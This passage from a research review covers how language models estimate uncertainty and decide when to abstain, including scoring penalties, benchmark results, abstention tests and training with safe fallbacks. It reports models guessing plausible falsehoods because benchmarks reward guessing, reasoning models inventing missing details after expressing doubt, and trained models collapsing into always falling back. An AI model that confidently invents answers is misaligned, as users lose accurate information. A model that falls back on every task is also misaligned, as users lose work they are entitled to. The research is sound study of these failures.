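| What dose should my patient take? | The dose depends on her weight, which the doctor has not given | Ask for the weight |
| Why did the drug fail in children? | Nobody has tested it in children | Point this out |
| Will patient A respond? | The outcome is a matter of chance | Give a probability of 2/3 |
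| What is one side effect of the drug? | Several answers are right | Name any of them |

These cases do not fit neatly into the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classes ambiguity as aleatoric (irreducible) because the doubt comes from the question, not from a gap in the model's knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that a clarifying question can remove the ambiguity. Both are right, but they consider different sources of information. More training data would not tell the model the patient's weight, but the doctor could. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models.

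A confidence score alone is not enough to choose the right reply. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a dose and about a trial result, and the model's best answer to each question has a 50% chance of being right. The model has the right dose for a heavy patient and for a light one, so asking for the patient's weight lowers the chance of error from 0.5 to zero. Asking the doctor about the trial does not lower it if she has not read the trial, but a search might find the result. The total uncertainty T is the same for both questions, but the value of asking the doctor is 0.5 for the dose and zero for the trial result.

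When the outcome is a matter of chance, neither asking nor searching helps, so the model should state the probability. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no training data or context could improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state plausible falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. They propose adding a marking scheme to each question: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score from answering is

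p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t) points, so abstaining loses 1 − t times as much as an error.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
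|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

Plain accuracy corresponds to t = 0, where a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark every answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

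OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below give the score per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

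o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse their ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that never answered would score higher than both.

Training on text also leaves models to guess at many facts. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are calibrated after this initial training, its error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The share seen once matters because it estimates how much the data leave out altogether. A finished system could avoid these errors by answering from a database and otherwise replying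 "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested whether a stated penalty changes which methods look worthwhile. It used SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A simple method for reducing errors generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary marking, it reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the marking scheme, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the method chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

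Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though under the instructions it should have answered only when it was more than 75% confident. Stating a threshold therefore does not ensure that a model can apply it.

The right penalty also depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. They acknowledge that there are other possible replies besides right, wrong and "I don't know", but their scheme gives no credit for a clarifying question as such or for a well-judged probability.

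### Recent scores with a penalty for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a factual benchmark whose score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. At its launch in November 2025, four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 67. The benchmark's October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

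Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. When it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer more than half the time, rather than a partial answer or a refusal. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about −29, although the model might abstain more often if the instructions stated that penalty.

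Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. The rate does not measure how useful a model is, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

### Estimating doubt from a model's answers

To apply a threshold, a system needs an estimate of p. It could use the probability of the answer's exact words, but the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. A common alternative is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten samples date a treaty to 1912 five times, 1915 three times and 1920 twice. The entropy of these three groups is 1.49 bits. If all ten samples were worded differently, treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits.

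Checking whether sampled answers agree is useful because a model without the relevant knowledge often gives arbitrary answers that contradict one another, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. But a model can also repeat the same false answer every time, and this check would not reveal that error.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This takes little extra computation and works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. Like the entropy of the groups, the number does not show where the doubt comes from.

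Rephrasing a question can separate ambiguity from ignorance. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes methods that generate several clarified or altered versions of a question and measure how much the answers vary. Suppose a doctor leaves out the patient's weight and the model gives two doses equally often, so its answers have one bit of entropy. The system then asks separately about a heavy patient and a light one. If the model consistently gives one dose for the heavy patient and the other for the light one, ambiguity accounts for the whole bit. If it still gives each dose half the time for both patients, ambiguity accounts for none of it.

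The calculation has the same form as the log-loss split, with clarified questions in place of candidate models. Part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which clarification is right, and the doctor could remove that part by answering a question. *Mind the Ambiguity* describes these methods as too slow for answering medical questions in real time because they need many more queries.

Repeated prompting follows the same logic as the paired-answer method of Johnson and colleagues. The developer puts one candidate answer into the prompt and checks whether the model becomes more likely to give it again. A large increase suggests that the model does not know the answer, rather than that the question has several right answers. This test can mislead if the model copies answers from its prompt or avoids repeating them.

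### Tests of ignorance and ambiguity

Many evaluations leave out ambiguous questions, so they cannot test whether these methods distinguish a model's ignorance from ambiguity in the question. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses factual and mathematical questions with clear answers and treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible.

*Why Don't You Know?* addresses this gap with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits essential information, such as which person or event it is about, so the right reply is to ask for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked each one and edited it where necessary.

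The researchers tested 16 methods on five language models. They measured how well each method's doubt score picked out the bad replies, on a scale where 1 is an ideal ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows four of the methods, with scores averaged over the five models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three types |
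|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Entropy of answers grouped by meaning | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density, which combines probability and meaning | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, every method did worse when questions had several right answers or were ambiguous, but for opposite reasons. If eight answers are equally good, a well-informed model may give each a probability of 1/8. The entropy is then 3 bits, the same as for a model guessing at random among eight answers of which only one is right. With ambiguous questions, the models usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently. These answers had lower doubt scores than ordinary wrong answers, and the models almost never asked for clarification.

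The results vary somewhat between models, which the averages don't show. For Qwen-2.5-14B, seven of the 16 methods did slightly better on questions with several right answers than on questions with one, and four did so for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The failure with several right answers does not in itself require separating kinds of uncertainty. If all eight answers are acceptable, the expected loss from giving any of them is zero, so the total rule would answer. The entropy is high because it measures uncertainty about which answer the model will give, while the decision depends on whether that answer will be acceptable. Adding up the probabilities of all the acceptable answers would give the probability that the model's answer is acceptable, but a system first has to identify them.

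Ambiguity also makes estimates of total uncertainty wrong. If the user is equally likely to mean either of two people, an answer about one of them has at least a 50% chance of being wrong, however consistently the model repeats it. An accurate estimate of the total would be enough for the system to decline to answer, but it would need to identify the ambiguity to decide to ask the user instead of searching.

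*Why Don't You Know?* uses short, factual questions in English, and its main experiments exclude reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The same decline appeared in a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The paper reports that Tomov and colleagues (2026) found that such methods performed close to chance when questions were ambiguous.

### Questions that no one could answer as asked

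*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests what models reply, not how well their doubt scores rank the replies. It combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

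Some of the mathematical questions are standard problems with the opening information removed. For example, the question might be how much money Anna has left, with no mention of how much she started with or spent. Any reply that expresses uncertainty, requests clarification or points out what is wrong with the question counts as abstention. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

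Recall for the 20 models varied widely between datasets, from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on a medical set called MediQ. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with additional reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing details and gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

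The researchers also compared versions of one model from successive stages of training. The stage that rewarded answers a program could check made the model abstain less. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, because "I don't know" usually counts as a failure under such rewards. A carefully written instruction made the model abstain more but did not solve the problem.

These results come from models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The measurements also depend on a small language model's judgements of whether each reply was an abstention, which agreed with people's judgements 88% of the time. The main recall figures do not penalise unnecessary abstention, although Kirichenko and colleagues report that it was generally uncommon.

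In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that five reasoning models recognize when a problem lacks necessary information. Most models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable mathematical problems, even though the instructions allowed "I don't know". When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, the models often abstained correctly on problems they otherwise failed. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, usually with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

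Liu and colleagues then used such a classifier to monitor the reasoning and encourage abstention when it detected an unanswerable problem.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems: before | After | Right on answerable problems: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

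Much of the failure therefore came from how the models used information they already had, so adding more facts to the training data would not necessarily correct it.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use phrases in a model's written reasoning to decide when to stop it, which requires no access to the model's internals. They compiled 102 expressions that suggest a problem lacks information, such as "without the details". Every 250 tokens (words or parts of words), their system divides the number of these expressions by the length of the reasoning so far and stops the model if the result exceeds a threshold.

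To set the threshold, the developer runs the model on answerable problems and records the highest value reached on each. With 99 problems and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. A new answerable problem has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it if the problem comes from the same population. The developer needs no examples of unanswerable questions for this step, which is useful because users can leave out information in many ways. After a stop, the system can ask the user for clarification, summarise the doubt or abstain.

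### Quitting in the middle of reasoning

A clear question can still be too hard for the model. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat abstention as an action the model can take at any point in its reasoning. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and quitting earns a fixed amount r. Let V be the chance that the final answer will be right, given everything written so far. The rule is to quit as soon as V falls below r.

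If V is known exactly, this rule has at least as high an expected reward as never quitting, or as deciding from the question alone. But it can quit too soon. Suppose r is 0.3 and V is 0.25, because the next step has a 1/4 chance of finding a certain solution and otherwise leads nowhere. Quitting now earns 0.3. Taking one more step and quitting only if it fails has an expected reward of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475

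Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting. They show that the quitting rule does at least as well as waiting until a fixed later point if reasoning that falls below the threshold cannot recover by that point.

In practice, the system has to estimate V. The researchers trained a small network to use the model's internal activations at each token to predict whether the final answer would be right. They tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematical problems.

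| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy on the 10% answered, quitting rule | Accuracy on the 10% answered, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% | 75% |

With the quitting rule, Phi-3 answered about 6% of the problems correctly and about 4% incorrectly. When it answered every problem, these figures were 16% and 84%. Whether the drop in wrong answers justifies losing some right ones depends on the penalty for errors. The rule uses only the total chance of failure, so it would quit both when the model doesn't know a theorem it needs and when the problem omits a necessary number.

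### Training models to fail gracefully

The methods above add a stopping rule to an existing model. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues instead train the model to choose between attempting a task and taking a safe fallback. The fallback for a mathematical problem is to abstain, while an agent might undo its changes or pass the task to another model.

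The natural approach is to give a reward of 1 for success, c for falling back and 0 for an error. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds c, so c plays the same role as the threshold t. However, training with this reward can produce a model that always falls back. If the model succeeds at only 20% of its attempts early in training and c is 0.4, falling back gives a higher average reward, so training makes attempts rarer. Standard methods train the model on the outcomes of its own attempts, so as attempts disappear, it gets almost no signal for improving.

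This happened in a maze task where a safe square was much easier to reach than the goal. With a standard training method, every tested c of 0.3 or more led to a model that always went to the safe square. At c = 0.1, the model almost entirely stopped using the safe square.

Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log(chance of success) + c · log(1 − chance of error)

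The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. The second term discourages errors. One model was trained with several values of c, and each problem included an instruction matching the value used. These instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses.

On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. The success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. In Minesweeper, the method increased successes and reduced errors.

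The new objective is not the same as the threshold rule, though. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a fixed chance q of success. If q is at least c, the objective is highest when the model always attempts the problem. If q is below c, it is highest when the model attempts the problem with probability

(1 − c)/(1 − q)

At c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the model should attempt the problem 22% of the time, whereas the threshold rule would never attempt it. The reported AIME results are consistent with this, since the cautious model would average at most 0.76 under the original rewards, slightly less than the 0.80 from always falling back. The method avoids the collapse in training by accepting some attempts that the original rewards would not justify.

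### Confidence over long tasks

When an agent makes many decisions in a row, its confidence in each step may be a poor guide to whether it will get the whole task right. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If one misunderstanding causes every error, so that the steps are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 95%. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, it is 50%. The confidence in each step is calibrated in all three cases, but the chance of getting the whole task right differs. As with the repeated drug treatments for patients A and B, the missing information is how the outcomes depend on one another.

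Lin and colleagues measured this problem in four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were related, since each step builds on what the agent has already done. The models' stated confidence was not consistently better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Some of the uncertainty came from unreliable tools and changing environments, which an agent cannot assess by examining its own answers.

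A forecast of failure is useful only if it comes early enough to act on, so Lin and colleagues assessed confidence at several points during each task.

Averaging over those points can hide errors. Suppose an agent always states 80% confidence, but is right 90% of the time at early checkpoints and 70% of the time at late ones. With equal numbers of each, its confidence looks perfectly calibrated overall, although it is too high late in the task. Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence only when they analysed tasks of different lengths separately.
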